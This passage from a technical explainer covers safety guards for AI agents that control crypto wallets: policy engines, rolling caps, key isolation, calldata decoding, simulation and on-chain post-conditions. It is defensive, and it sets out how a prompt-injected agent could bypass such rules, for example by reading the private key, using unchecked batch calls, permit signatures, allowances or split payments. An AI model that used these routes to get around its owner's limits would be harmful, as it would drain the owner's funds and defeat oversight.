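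Short programs can also contain serious mistakes. Ghosh's guard is about 300 lines of Python, and an independent audit found a flaw in the first version. When the wallet made a payment, the guard credited the amount in the calldata rather than the amount the recipient received. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer and send it to the token's owner, so a thief who controlled such a token could keep part of each payment while the guard counted all of it as paid.

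Better design can move work out of the judging step. Alqithami proposes a typed form for requests and a Policy Decision Record, which would let the signer verify that a separate program had checked the request against the owner's policy. The program that judges the swap then compares a few named fields with written rules. A developer can go further and permit only swaps of vetted tokens through one exchange, with exact allowances and a minimum based on an independent price. Judging is then easy, probably easier than parsing. This is the strongest objection to the claim that judging is harder than drafting, and it suggests that the difficulty depends on how much the wallet is allowed to do. An owner who wants to use new tokens and unfamiliar contracts has to give up most of that simplicity.

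### Which parts are hard

Nobody has measured parsing and safety on a common scale, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement. The claim that safety is harder is too broad if it covers the whole engine. Caps, expiry dates, allowlists, exact allowances and a check that the calldata matches a typed request are all easier to build than a good parser. Each applies a written rule to facts that are available, and a developer can test the code exhaustively or prove it correct.

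State drift is harder, but the engine can handle it by attaching post-conditions to the transaction. A budget only partly addresses slow drains, because it limits the loss without preventing it.

Judging a transaction is harder than drafting it when the draft breaks no written rule. The engine has to predict how an unfamiliar contract will behave, or decide whether the owner would object to something the policy doesn't cover, while an attacker searches for cases it gets wrong. Requests that harm other people are even harder to judge, because a payment of 500 USDC to a landlord and one to a fraudster can differ only in the recipient's address.

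## Written rules and the place where they are enforced

An owner might write that the wallet may trade only on Ethereum, only through one exchange, and for no more than 1,000 USDC at a time. The policy engine, the part of the safety engine that applies such rules, is ordinary code, so it always gives the same answer for the same draft, rules and running totals. It protects the owner only if the rules cover every way money can leave the wallet and nobody can get a signature without going through the engine.

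### How a policy engine decides

A sound policy engine takes each draft through the same steps:

1. Normalise the draft: decode the calldata, unpack any calls inside other calls, put addresses in one standard form and convert amounts to common units.
2. Refuse if the owner has stopped all activity or the policy has expired.
3. Refuse if any rule forbids the draft.
4. Refuse unless some rule permits it.
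5. Check that the amount fits the remaining budget and, in the same step, reserve it.
6. Send the draft to the signer.
7. Release the reserved amount if the transaction fails, or record the amount actually spent if it succeeds.

Turnkey, a company that holds keys and signs transactions for other firms' applications, checks each request against every rule. According to Turnkey's *Policy overview*, it refuses a request if any deny rule matches, even if an allow rule also matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one allow rule matches and refuses it if none does. If enough root users (the account's administrators) approve a request, it skips the rules.

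The order of the owner's rules does not matter in this scheme, but it can in a system that applies them one after another. *Policy Ordering and Composition*, from Chainlink's documentation for smart-contract developers, gives the example of a token with an identity check, a cap on transfers and a rule that lets administrators bypass checks. Administrators skip the other two rules if the bypass comes first, but have to satisfy both if it comes last.

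A default of refusing requests must also apply when the owner forgot to write any rules. Silence Laboratories' signing software refuses any request that no rule matches, but it lets a key with no policy attached sign anything. OpenKMS, a small key-management project, makes the safer choice. According to its *Policy Authoring*, a key signs nothing if the list of permitted programs is empty.

Turnkey's engine skips a whole rule when its condition refers to a field that the request doesn't have. This is safe for an allow rule, because the request then needs permission from elsewhere, but dangerous for a deny rule, because an allow rule can still let the request through. A deny rule can also fail because of letter case. For one type of signed message, the engine writes addresses in mixed case, so a deny rule with the address in lowercase never matches. A wallet owner is therefore better off writing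 a limit as part of a permission ("allow sales up to 1,000 USDC") than as a separate prohibition ("forbid sales above 1,000 USDC").

### The types of rule

The table gives a small policy for the running example, with one setting for each common type of rule.

| Type of rule | Setting in the example policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | Sell at most 1,000 USDC | Many smaller transactions |
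| Cap per period | Sell at most 2,000 USDC in any 24 hours | A steady loss over many days |
| Allowed recipients | The ETH goes only to the owner's address | A bad price |
| Allowed contracts and functions | On the exchange, only `swapExactTokensForETH`; on the USDC contract, only the function that sets an allowance | Whatever those functions do internally |
| Allowance limit | Only the exchange may receive an allowance, and only for the amount the swap sells | Allowances that already exist |
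| Chain limit | Chain 1 only | Anything on that chain |
| Rate limit | At most ten signatures an hour | A few large transactions |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | Anything before that date |

An expiry date works only if the engine has its own clock. Turnkey uses its server's time, so the caller can't supply a false time. Turnkey's *Time-based policies* describes these rules as in early access, so customers have to ask for them.

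### One policy, two drafts

Suppose the owner has already sold 1,200 USDC in the past 24 hours and now asks to swap 500 more for ETH. The parsing layer drafts two calls. The call to the USDC contract gives the exchange an allowance of 500,000,000 units, exactly the amount the swap sells. The call to the exchange uses the permitted function and sends the ETH to the owner. The sale is below 1,000 USDC and brings the daily total to 1,700, so the engine reserves 500 USDC and passes both calls to the signer.

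In the variant, the draft sets an unlimited allowance, which saves the gas for setting another one before the next swap. The amount becomes 2^256 − 1 units, the largest number that fits in a 32-byte block, or about 1.16 × 10^71 USDC. The call to the exchange is unchanged and still sells 500 USDC, so only the allowance limit detects the change. The engine refuses the allowance call and must also refuse the swap, which would revert without an allowance and waste the gas.

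A less careful policy would pass both drafts. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets*, a guide for developers, gives four sample rules for an agent that trades:

- The agent may sign transactions on its own wallet.
- The agent may sign calls to one named exchange.
- The agent may not sign a transaction worth more than 0.5 ETH.
- The agent and a person together may sign a transaction worth more than 0.1 ETH.

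The two thresholds apply only to the transaction's value field, which is zero when the owner sells USDC, so a sale of 500,000 USDC would pass, and so would an unlimited allowance. The first rule also makes two of the others ineffective. Because one matching allow rule is enough, the agent can call any contract and never needs a person's approval. Deleting the first rule would restore the restriction to one exchange. Trades there between 0.1 and 0.5 ETH would still go through without approval, because the exchange rule permits them on the agent's signature alone.

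The same company's rule language can do much better. Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* explains how a developer can upload a description of the contract's functions and then write rules about named arguments, such as a maximum amount and one permitted recipient. But conditions can't use numbers outside the signed 128-bit range, and an unlimited allowance is far larger. If the oversized number causes an error, a rule that forbids large allowances would not block an unlimited one, but a rule that permits allowances only up to a maximum still would.

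### Keeping the running total correct

A cap per period needs a memory of earlier transactions. If S is the amount spent in the last 24 hours, R the amount reserved for transactions still in progress, a the new amount and L the limit, the engine may sign only when

S + R + a ≤ L

Without R, two requests can use the same budget. Suppose S is 1,200 USDC, L is 2,000, and two swaps of 500 arrive together. The engine computes 1,700 for each and signs both, and the total reaches 2,200. If it checks and reserves in one indivisible step, it computes 2,200 for the later swap and refuses it.

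MetaMask, a widely used wallet, has a version for AI agents that limits how much value can leave in 24 hours. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* says the service estimates a transaction's value before signing but adds it to the total only after submitting the transaction. Unless the service also reserves the amount or handles requests one at a time, two transactions that together exceed the limit could both pass before the first is added to the total.

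The engine can also release held money too early. A timeout doesn't prove that a transaction failed, because a signed transaction may wait in the public queue and execute hours later. The engine can safely release the 500 USDC once the network has finalized a block in which the swap reverted or another transaction used the same nonce. Coinbase has a similar rule for agents' small payments for market data. After a timeout, the agent must repeat the request with the same identifier, because a request with a new one can put a second hold on the money.

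Limits in dollars also depend on a price. If the engine's price for ETH is stuck at $2,500 while the market has risen to $3,000, a sale of 0.4 ETH counts as $1,000 even though the ETH is worth $1,200. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, excluding fees, and warns that a market order can cost more than the estimate. If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value the order, it refuses the order. A cap in units of the token doesn't depend on a price. This works well for USDC, but the dollar value of a 0.4 ETH cap changes from week to week.

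Splitting a payment can get around a per-transaction cap or a threshold above which a person must approve. Five payments of 0.1 ETH move 0.5 ETH in total, but none of them exceeds a threshold of 0.1 ETH. Cobo, a company that stores cryptocurrency for businesses, therefore checks each transfer against both a per-transaction cap and a limit on the rolling total. The total has to be rolling because a limit that resets at midnight would let an agent spend 2,000 USDC at 23:59 and another 2,000 two minutes later.

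Even a rolling daily limit of 2,000 USDC allows a loss of 60,000 USDC in 30 days. Circle, the company that issues USDC, requires owners who set their own limits to cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. A monthly cap of 5,000 USDC would stop the losses on the third day. Owners can apply the caps across all the Ethereum-type chains that the wallet supports. If each chain had only its own limit, an agent on five chains could spend up to the limit on each.

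### Routes that the rules miss

A rule may check a transaction's outer call correctly and miss the calls inside it. Many smart-contract wallets can run a list of calls in one batch, and MetaMask's *Architecture* says its agent wallet combines the allowance and the trade this way where the chain and account permit. The outer call then names only a general function for running batches. A sample rule in Turnkey's Ethereum guide goes further by requiring every call in the batch to go to one permitted contract and send no ETH, but it doesn't examine the inner calldata. If USDC were the permitted contract, a batch could include an unlimited allowance and still comply.

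Some transfers never appear in the outer transaction or its batch. On Solana, a blockchain with a different transaction format, Turnkey detects only top-level transfers and misses those that another program makes while it runs. An engine has to simulate the draft transaction to detect them.

Allowances can bypass an allowlist in a simpler way. Circle explains that its contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls, not who receives the allowance. For swaps that need a new allowance to work, the owner must put the USDC contract on the list, and the agent can then give an allowance to anyone unless the owner adds a separate rule about recipients. A new rule doesn't cancel old allowances, and their holders can use them without sending Circle a request.

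An allowlist also identifies a contract by its address, but what the contract does can change while the address stays the same. Many contracts, including USDC, are proxies. A proxy is a permanent contract that forwards each call to a second contract, which an administrator can replace. An engine can store a fingerprint of the second contract's code, since the proxy's own code stays the same, and refuse the transaction if the fingerprint no longer matches. It would still miss a replacement made between the check and the execution.

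Signed messages can move money without the wallet sending any transaction. A USDC owner can sign a message called a permit, which anyone can submit, paying the gas. The USDC contract then sets the allowance written in the permit. Another kind of message authorises a transfer directly. An engine that examines only transactions misses both. MetaMask says its 24-hour total leaves out signatures such as those for Permit2, a Uniswap contract that accepts one message covering several tokens.

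Turnkey lets developers write rules for these messages, but the rules are easy to get wrong. A sample rule in its Ethereum guide is meant to keep Permit2 permissions below 100 USDC, but it accepts a message if any one permission in it is small enough. A second permission in the same message could cover any amount of any token. The rule would need to test every permission and specify who may use them.

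Some signers accept a digest without the message behind it, and nobody can work out from the digest what the signature would authorise. Turnkey warns that if a key is allowed to sign such data, no rule can stop it from signing away control of the account. The company advises letting such a key sign messages only in a readable, typed format.

### Why the model must not reach the key

Algithami calls signing authority a bearer asset, and the network doesn't check whether a policy engine approved a transaction. If the model can read the private key, anyone who can inject text into the model may be able to get a transaction signed with other software, bypassing the engine's rules.

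LambdaClass says an agent can't escape the limits in its library by importing a different module. This is true if the agent can only use the wallet functions the library gives it. An agent that can also run its own programs or read files could load the key into an ordinary library. The company's article shows that a few lines of code using such a library are enough to send a payment without any limit.

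MetaMask offers both arrangements. Its server wallet keeps the key in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose memory other software can't read. An owner can instead supply an existing seed phrase, the list of words from which wallets compute private keys, and store it as a setting on the computer where the agent runs. The company's trading modes, which apply allowlists and the 24-hour limit, cover only the server wallet. Owners who keep the key themselves lose those rules and may leave the key where the model can read it.

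A model with an administrator's powers can bypass a wallet's rules without holding the key. Turnkey warns developers never to make an agent a root user, because root users bypass its policy engine. Turnkey's *End-User Delegated Agent Signing* describes one way of setting up an agent that briefly makes it a root user. If the next step fails, the agent may remain one.

### Where the rules can run

The rules can run in several places, and each requires a thief to compromise something different.

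| Where the rules run | What a thief has to compromise |
|---|---|
| The model's own process | The process, or any tool that lets the model run code or read files |
| A separate server | The server, an administrator's account or the owner's login |
| A secure enclave | The enclave's hardware or code, or an administrator's credentials |
| Split-key signing | Enough holders of key shares, or a rule check on which they all rely |
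| A hardware device | The device, or the owner's judgement of what its screen shows |
| A smart-contract wallet | The contract's code, or a key that can change or bypass its rules |

Moving the rules and the key to a separate server improves safety the most, because a manipulated model can then only send requests. But the owner then has to trust the company that runs the server and everyone who can log in to it.

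An enclave reduces the need for that trust. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code the enclave is running, so others can detect a change to the code. Turnkey says it evaluates rules inside the same hardware boundary that protects the keys. It also claims, in marketing material about a customer, that even a compromised application server can't get a signature the policy doesn't allow. These are the seller's claims, and they hold only if the hardware has no flaws. A thief who controls the application can still request anything the policy permits.

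In split-key signing, several computers each hold a share of the key and produce a signature together without assembling the whole key. A thief who steals one share can't sign if a signature needs two. But splitting the key doesn't enforce the wallet's rules. Ripple, a payments company, says that in its wallet service a policy engine checks the transaction, people approve it if necessary, and the share holders then sign. If the share holders sign whatever the policy engine sends them, a thief who controls the policy engine doesn't need any shares. To prevent this, at least one holder whose share is necessary has to check the transaction against the rules independently.

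A hardware wallet keeps the key in a small device with its own screen and buttons. Malicious software on the owner's computer can't press the buttons, but it can send a transaction whose calldata the device can't translate into readable text, and the owner may approve it anyway. The device is also unsuitable for an agent that trades while the owner is asleep. It is better suited to holding the key that authorizes changes to the policy.

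### Rules in the wallet's own code

The network ignores other wallets' written rules, but it enforces those of a smart-contract wallet because they are part of the code it executes. The agent holds only a session key. In LambdaClass's example, the key can sign a limited number of transactions within one hour, each for up to 0.1 ETH and only to named contracts. The same limits apply to anyone who steals the key.

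In ERC-4337, a widely used standard for these wallets, the session key signs a request called a user operation. An outside program called a bundler packs one or more of these requests into an ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract called the entry point. The entry point calls the wallet's validation function, which checks the signature and can check the session key's limits. If validation succeeds, the entry point calls the wallet to carry out the request.

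The chain also simplifies the running total, since it executes transactions one at a time. If the wallet updates its counter in the same call that makes the payment, a revert cancels both, and the engine doesn't need to release anything. However, the entry point validates all the requests in a bundle before it carries out any of them, so a wallet that checks its budget during validation but updates the counter later could accept two requests for the same money.

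A contract can't look up the price of ETH in dollars unless another contract supplies it, so on-chain limits usually count tokens. Each chain also has its own copy of the wallet and its own counter, and a bug in the wallet's code exposes every account that uses it. *Agentic wallet contracts*, from the documentation of TON, a blockchain with its own smart contract format, describes a wallet that stores the owner's address and the agent's key separately, and marks it as an unaudited preview to use only for experiments.

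EIP-7702 lets the owner of an ordinary account sign an authorization that names a contract, and the account then runs that contract's code when anyone calls it. The original private key can still sign plain transactions, which the code's limits don't affect. The agent must therefore hold only a session key.

Signing the authorization is itself dangerous. Turnkey explains that anyone who has it can submit it, that it stays in force until another replaces it, and that one with chain identifier 0 is valid on every Ethereum-type chain. If the named contract doesn't check who is calling, anyone can take the money. The company recommends listing permitted contracts rather than forbidden ones, since an attacker can always deploy a new contract that a list of forbidden ones would miss.

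Two further proposals cover how wallets grant limited powers. ERC-7715 defines how an application asks a wallet for a permission, such as spending a set amount each day, and ERC-7710 defines how another account uses authority that a smart-contract wallet has delegated to it. They let different wallets and applications work together, but the reliability of the limits still depends on the code that enforces them.

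### What four companies offered in late 2026

On 11 November 2026, Coinbase announced Agent Controls for its service Coinbase for Agents, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports. The owner can set a maximum for each trade, a maximum for 24 hours and an automatic stop based on the portfolio's percentage loss. If the stop is set at 5%, according to The Paypers, the agent's trading halts once the portfolio is down by more than 5% and stays off until the owner turns it back on. The limits run on Coinbase's servers, and the owner changes them through a login that the agent doesn't have. Coinbase planned to add a setting later that restricts the agent to certain products, such as cryptocurrency but not shares.

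This service trades in the owner's account on the exchange, so the swap is an order rather than a draft transaction and needs no calldata or allowance. According to Coinbase, no tool can withdraw money from the account, apart from payments of up to 5 USDC each to approved data providers. A manipulated agent could trade badly but couldn't send the owner's coins to a thief's address. The agent's orders have no limit unless the owner sets the caps, which don't apply to orders that close a position or to conversions between currencies. The caps also don't correct misunderstandings. Coinbase warns that weaker models may buy ETH with dollars when the owner meant USDC, and the cap allows a $500 order either way.

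MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares the two settings of its agent wallet. Guard Mode applies the 24-hour limit and allowlists for networks, addresses and token recipients, and any transaction outside them needs the owner's approval. Beast Mode drops the allowlists and the limit, and asks for approval only when a scanner flags a transaction as malicious or risky. The 24-hour total counts what leaves the wallet without subtracting what comes back. In the company's example, swapping $10 of USDC for ETH and then the ETH for another token counts as $20. The running example therefore uses up $500 of the limit, although the owner still has about $500 in ETH. When the service can't simulate a transaction, the total may not include its value, and MetaMask tells owners to rely on their allowlists instead.

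Circle caps its agent wallets at 100 USDC a month by default, so the running example would fail unless the owner had raised the limit. This cap handles the unlimited allowance better than a cap on trades would, because an allowance counts at its full amount when the agent requests it, and an unlimited one exceeds any cap. But the caps cover only spending in USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token, so selling ETH for USDC, the reverse of the example, doesn't count towards them.

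Turnkey sells tools for developers to write their own policies, which leaves them responsible for any gaps. Its rules can name a contract, a function, an argument or a field in a signed message, so it is the only one of the four that could express nearly all of the example policy's limits on individual calls. For emergencies, Turnkey suggests preparing a deny rule that blocks all signing by a wallet. This rule overrides every allow rule, and software can switch it on when something looks wrong.

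## Decoding and simulating a transaction before signing

A rule such as "sell at most 1,000 USDC" works only if the engine checks it against the correct amount. If the engine took that amount from the model's description, a manipulated model could describe a swap of 500 USDC but draft a different transaction. The engine therefore decodes and simulates the drafted transaction to find the amount.

### Reading the calldata

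Calldata has no labels. The *Application Binary Interface Specification* for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, explains that a decoder needs a schema that lists the contract's functions and their argument types. Without a schema, a block that holds 500,000,000 could be an amount of USDC or a date in November 1985, counted in seconds since 1970. Developers usually publish the schema with the contract's source code.

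For the running example, a careful decoder works as follows:

1. Take the contract's address from the draft and find the schema for that address.
2. Match the first four bytes to a function. The call to the exchange begins with `18cbafe5`, which is `swapExactTokensForETH`.
3. Read the function's five arguments from the remaining blocks, as the schema directs.
4. Encode those values again and compare the result with the original bytes. Any difference means that the decoder skipped or misread something.
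5. If a value is itself a call, as in a batch, repeat the process for that call with the schema of the contract it goes to.

If the engine can't decode one call in a draft transaction, it should treat the whole draft as unreadable. Otherwise a thief could put the harmful call in the part that the engine can't decode.

When developers don't publish a contract's source code, public databases can suggest a function's name from the four bytes that identify it. *Solidity Method Selectors*, a programmer's blog post, describes one such database with over a million entries. Among a million functions, chance alone would produce over a hundred pairs with the same four bytes. The post calls a match very unlikely, which is true only of any one pair. A thief can also generate names until one matches another function's four bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts and perhaps an hour on an ordinary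 computer. Even the right name is weak evidence of what a function does, because the contract's author chose it. A function called "claim" can take money instead of paying it.

The engine should therefore treat a function name from a database as a guess. If the policy lists permitted functions, the engine refuses the draft. If the policy is looser, the engine can rely on the simulated effects alone and ask the owner. Complicated transactions often involve contracts with no verified schema. In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 187 Ethereum transactions with 5 to 30 token transfers each, and 20.2% of the contracts involved had none.

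### Running the draft on a copy

Simulating a transaction shows what a contract does with a call, which decoding can't. The software runs the unsigned transaction on a temporary copy of the chain's state at the latest block, as if the owner had signed it, then records the changes and discards the copy. It doesn't have to copy the whole ledger, since it can fetch each balance or stored value when a contract first reads it.

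Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* is a standard simulation request that a wallet can send to a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the chain. The node runs a list of calls in order, each starting from the state the previous call left. The order matters in the running example because the swap would fail without the allowance.

Two of the method's settings, ETH transfer tracing and validation, are off by default. Without tracing, the log shows 500 USDC leaving but no ETH reaching the owner. Without validation, the simulation can succeed for an account that couldn't pay for the gas. Tenderly, a company that runs simulations for developers, supports neither setting in its version, according to its documentation, *eth_simulateV1*. An engine that uses such a service has to compare the owner's ETH balance before and after the calls, and separately check the nonce and whether the account can pay for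 the gas.

The simulation should also go through the same steps as the real transaction. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a tool for decentralised organisations, whose members vote on proposals that then run as code. The tool looks for proposals whose code does not match their descriptions, and simulates each proposal through the whole voting process, not just the final step. The equivalent for a smart-contract wallet is to simulate the user operation from the entry point onwards, so that the session key's limits also apply in the simulation.

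### The record of effects

The engine turns the simulation into a short record that lists the change in each of the owner's balances, every new or larger allowance, any change in who controls the account or which code it runs, and the address where each asset ends up. The record includes the final address because assets often pass through several contracts on the way.

Peng and colleagues gave similar instructions to the people who labelled their transactions. The labellers had to mention fees and relevant allowances even when the overall result looked simple, and to prioritize changes of control even when almost no tokens moved. A theft from the exchange Bybit in early 2025 shows why changes of control matter. Operators approved a transaction that looked harmless on their screens but replaced the code that controlled Bybit's wallet. The company lost $1.5 billion, even though a list of that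 transaction's balance changes would have been empty.

In the running example, the pool keeps a fee of 0.3%, so only 498.5 of the 500 USDC count towards the trade. With reserves of 5,000,000 USDC and 2,000 ETH, the pool pays 2,000 × 498.5 / 5,000,498.5, or about 0.1994 ETH. An ordinary swap used about 126,000 units of gas in tests by Pan and colleagues. The allowance adds about 55,000 units, so at a price of 2 billionths of an ETH per unit, gas costs about 0.0004 ETH, or 90 cents.

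The table compares this swap with two harmful drafts. In one, the exchange is fake and pays in a worthless token. In the other, the batch contains an extra transfer.

| Effect | Honest swap | Fake exchange | Extra transfer in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC leaving | 500 to the pool | 500 to an unfamiliar contract | 500 to the pool and 1,000 to an unfamiliar address |
| ETH arriving | 0.1994 | 0 | 0.1994 |
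| Other tokens arriving | None | 0.1994 of a token with the symbol ETH | None |
| Allowances left over | None | None | None |
| Gas | About 0.0004 ETH | Similar | Similar |

The example policy in the previous section would refuse both harmful drafts, because it permits only one exchange and doesn't let the wallet send USDC to anyone directly. Owners who want to try new exchanges or pay other people can't use such a strict policy, so they depend more on the record.

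The record needs contract addresses, as the typed form did, because identifying tokens by symbol would make the fake exchange look legitimate. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 55,064 tokens that imitated the 100 largest ones, including 6,106 copies of USDC. Transfer logs are also unreliable for unknown tokens, because each token's contract writes its own log and can include transfers that the owner never made. For important assets, the engine should read balances from vetted token contracts before and after the calls.

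### Comparing the effects with the request

The engine then sorts the effects into what the owner asked for, ordinary costs, and everything else. For each asset the sum is simple:

unexplained change = simulated change − requested change − permitted costs

In the legitimate swap, the USDC balance changes by −500, as requested. With the extra transfer, it changes by −1,500, leaving −1,000 unexplained, so the engine rejects the transaction. The fake exchange causes no unexplained loss of USDC, but the 0.198 ETH that the owner required never arrives. The engine therefore has to check for missing gains as well as unexplained losses. Both checks give little protection if prompt injection has altered the request itself.

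Gas is an ordinary cost. The pool's fee is included in the price, so it doesn't need to be listed separately. Some wallets also charge for the service, perhaps 0.5% of the trade, or 2.50 USDC here. The engine should accept this charge only up to a fixed limit and only to a known address. Otherwise, a thief could pass off the extra 1,000 USDC as a fee.

### Checking the addresses

The extra transfer goes to an unfamiliar address, and the engine may check whether anyone has reported it. Several companies sell this information. Webacy's *Transaction simulation* describes a service that lists each transfer and allowance in a simulated draft, with separate risk ratings for the two parties and the asset.

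These ratings depend largely on past reports. A thief can create a new address in a moment, and nobody will report it until someone has lost money. The engine should treat the absence of reports as missing information, not as a sign of safety. An address's age and number of transactions help a little, but a thief can build up both by trading between their own accounts.

Look-alike addresses are easier to detect. A scammer watches for a payment and generates an address with the same first and last characters as the recipient's. The scammer then uses a tiny or worthless transfer to put the new address into the payer's history. Later the payer, or a model that looks up "the address I paid last week", may copy the wrong one. Dau and colleagues counted 4,209 payments to such addresses between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. About $70 million of this came from a single payment,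 to an address with the same first four and last six characters as the real one.

An engine can catch look-alike addresses by comparing each new recipient with the addresses the owner has paid before. Dau and colleagues looked for addresses that shared at least the first three and last three characters. Two random addresses match in those six places about once in 16.8 million (16^6). If the owner has paid 200 different addresses, this check would wrongly flag about one in 84,000 harmless new recipients, a far lower rate than that of the guard discussed earlier, which refused 2.5% of harmless drafts.

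The list of past recipients has to leave out zero-value transfers and transfers of unvetted tokens. Anyone can make a genuine token's contract log a zero-value transfer from another person's account. About 80% of the scam transfers of genuine tokens were logged as going from the victim to the scammer, so the scammer's address appeared in the history as one the victim had paid. The list should also cover all the owner's accounts, because some victims paid from an account that the scammer hadn't targeted.

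### Allowing for transactions that are still waiting

An ordinary simulation runs the draft as if it were the next transaction. OmniIntent, the system with its own language for requests, has a feasibility checker that accounts for transactions ahead of the draft in the public queue. Pan and colleagues write that the checker sorts pending transactions by gas price and fills a predicted next block with them. It then picks out those that could affect the draft, shuffles them into many different orders and simulates the draft in each. The system submits the draft if it succeeds in most of these runs and otherwise warns the owner.

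| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 83.6% | 97.1% | 84.5% |
| Feasibility checker | 99.2% | 100% | 99.1% |

Precision here appears to be the share of predicted successes that did succeed, and recall the share of actual successes that the method predicted. The checker took 226 milliseconds per transaction on average and always less than 400. A more cautious setting lowered its accuracy to 89.3%.

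The comparison method was weak, since the published figures imply that about 89% of the test transactions succeeded, and a rule that always predicted success would have beaten it. The transactions also came from scripts on a private chain, where the checker presumably had access to every pending transaction. On the public network, the checker would miss transactions sent through private channels, and it couldn't detect a sandwich trade that nobody had submitted yet.

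The checker predicts only whether a draft will run, and an unsafe draft can run too. For example, the extra transfer of 1,000 USDC would succeed in every order. An engine could use the same runs to help assess safety by recording the effects of each run and comparing the worst set with the request.

### Putting the effects into words

If the engine asks the owner to decide, the owner has to understand the record. Peng and colleagues tested how well language models explain transactions in three or four plain sentences. They gave each system the calls, token transfers and balance changes, and three researchers in decentralised finance graded the explanations. All the systems in the table used Qwen3-Max. MATEX, the paper's own system, divides the work among several agents, one of which checks the explanation against the simulation data and removes unsupported claims.

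| System | Outcome correct | Clear and concise | Individual transfers described faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 71.2% | 82.1% | 53.4% |
| One agent with search tools | 70.1% | 88.1% | 69.0% |
| MATEX | 76.0% | 94.0% | 75.1% |

All three systems' explanations were clear more often than they were correct. At least 18% of MATEX's explanations must have been clear but wrong about the outcome, so an owner can't judge an explanation by how well it reads. MATEX's lead on outcomes is also uncertain, because it fell behind the single attempt, 73.3% to 79.1%, when another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations. MATEX sometimes left out small fees and allowances, and a missing allowance could cost the owner the whole balance. Ordinary code should therefore print the list of effects, and the model's explanation should at most appear beside it.

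Even imperfect explanations helped users refuse malicious transactions. Peng and colleagues showed 20 users five transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones. The ten who saw only a standard display of the data refused 36% of the malicious transactions, and the ten who also had MATEX's explanations refused 88%. The two groups refused 12% and 8% of the harmless transactions, respectively, but the test was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Half of the transactions were malicious, far more than wallet owners meet in practice, and people who expect attacks are likely to read more carefully. MATEX also took an average of 39 seconds on complex transactions, which is a long time when prices are moving.

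### What a simulation can miss

A contract can read the time, the block number and the address that collects the block's fees. If a simulation supplies unrealistic values, a dishonest contract can detect the test and behave well only during it. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, lists this problem along with randomness and changes in state. Ethereum's method lets the engine choose these values, so it can run the draft transaction several times with different realistic ones and refuse to sign if the effects differ. A contract could still respond to something the engine didn't vary. Even an accurate simulation can fail to predict the outcome if the state changes before the transaction executes, a problem called state drift. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft of 143.45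 ETH, then worth about $461,000, that exploited this delay between simulation and execution.

Some tokens a wallet receives have no known price. If a draft transaction deposits 500 USDC in a new investment vault, the simulation shows 500 USDC leaving and some of the vault's own tokens arriving. Those tokens may be worth 500 USDC or nothing. The engine can add a withdrawal to the end of the simulation and check how much USDC comes back. This doesn't work for vaults that lock deposits for a period, and it doesn't show whether the vault will still pay next month.

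The simulation also stops when the draft transaction ends, so it shows an allowance as a permission, not a loss, and can't show whether someone will eventually take the tokens. The engine can calculate the amount at risk by taking the smaller of the allowance and the owner's remaining balance. If the owner held 3,000 USDC before the swap and has 2,500 left, an unlimited allowance immediately exposes all 2,500.

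Finally, the result depends on the node that supplies the chain's state. A hacked node could report false reserves for the pool, and the simulation would compute a false outcome without raising an error. Pan and colleagues designed OmniIntent to require a proof with the state a node supplies, such as a series of hashes linking a balance to the block's hash of the whole state. The engine needs a reliable copy of that last hash from another source, and it has to check that the block is recent, because a proof for an old block remains valid for that block. A simpler precaution is to run the simulation on nodes from two or three independent companies and refuse the transaction if the results for the same block differ. Neither method covers the public queue of pending transactions, because a node can leave some out and no proof would reveal the omission.

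## Conditions the chain checks at execution

State drift can make a transaction harmful after it has passed a correct check. After the engine simulates the draft, a trader can push up the price of ETH in the pool just before the swap, the owner of a token that deducts a fee from each transfer can raise the fee, or the administrator of an upgradeable contract can replace its code.

According to ScamSniffer, the victim of the 143.45 ETH theft mentioned in the previous section used a wallet that simulated a "Claim" function on a phishing site and showed a tiny amount of ETH arriving. The site then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet. ScamSniffer recommends refreshing the simulation before critical operations. A refresh during those 30 seconds should have revealed the change, but it wouldn't help if the attacker waited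 to change the state until after the victim signed.

*ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for AI agents that act on blockchains, requires a simulation before any commitment because execution is irreversible. That is also a reason to check the transaction at the moment of execution. Only the chain can make that check, and post-conditions are one way to do it.

### What a minimum output leaves open

Swaps already have one condition of this kind, the minimum output in the calldata, but it protects only one asset in one swap. The batch in the previous section that also sent 1,000 USDC to an unfamiliar address would satisfy it, since the full amount of ETH still arrives. The minimum also doesn't limit allowances or changes in who controls a contract. The model usually chooses the minimum, so a misled model can set it to zero, as happens in three of the attack families that Ghosh tested.

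Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing (preprint, September 2026), the guard whose failures appear in the earlier discussion of harmful sequences, extends the idea to the whole wallet. The guard calculates the conditions without relying on the model and proves that any outcome that meets them also satisfies the owner's policy.

### From a simulation to a set of conditions

The guard holds the signing key and handles each draft as follows:

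1. Simulate the calls on a copy of the chain.
2. Extract the effects: the change in each asset that has a price, the allowances left over, the payments to other people, and the owner of each contract that the wallet controls.
3. Refuse the draft if the effects break a structural rule. Money sent to ordinary accounts may go only to listed payees, up to a cap for each. No untrusted address may keep an allowance. The wallet's contracts must keep their owner. Tokens without a price may not enter or leave.
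4. Test a limit on losses for every price within a band, here 0.5% either side of a reference price.
5. Derive the post-conditions. No more of any asset may leave than in the simulation, at least 99% of each incoming amount must arrive, and assets that the draft doesn't involve may not decrease. Payees must receive what the simulation credited to them, and allowances and ownership must match the simulation.
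6. Prove that every outcome within these conditions also respects the limit on losses, again for every price in the band. If the proof fails, try once more with no tolerance on incoming amounts, and refuse the draft if it fails again.
7. Sign one call that contains both the draft's calls and the post-conditions.

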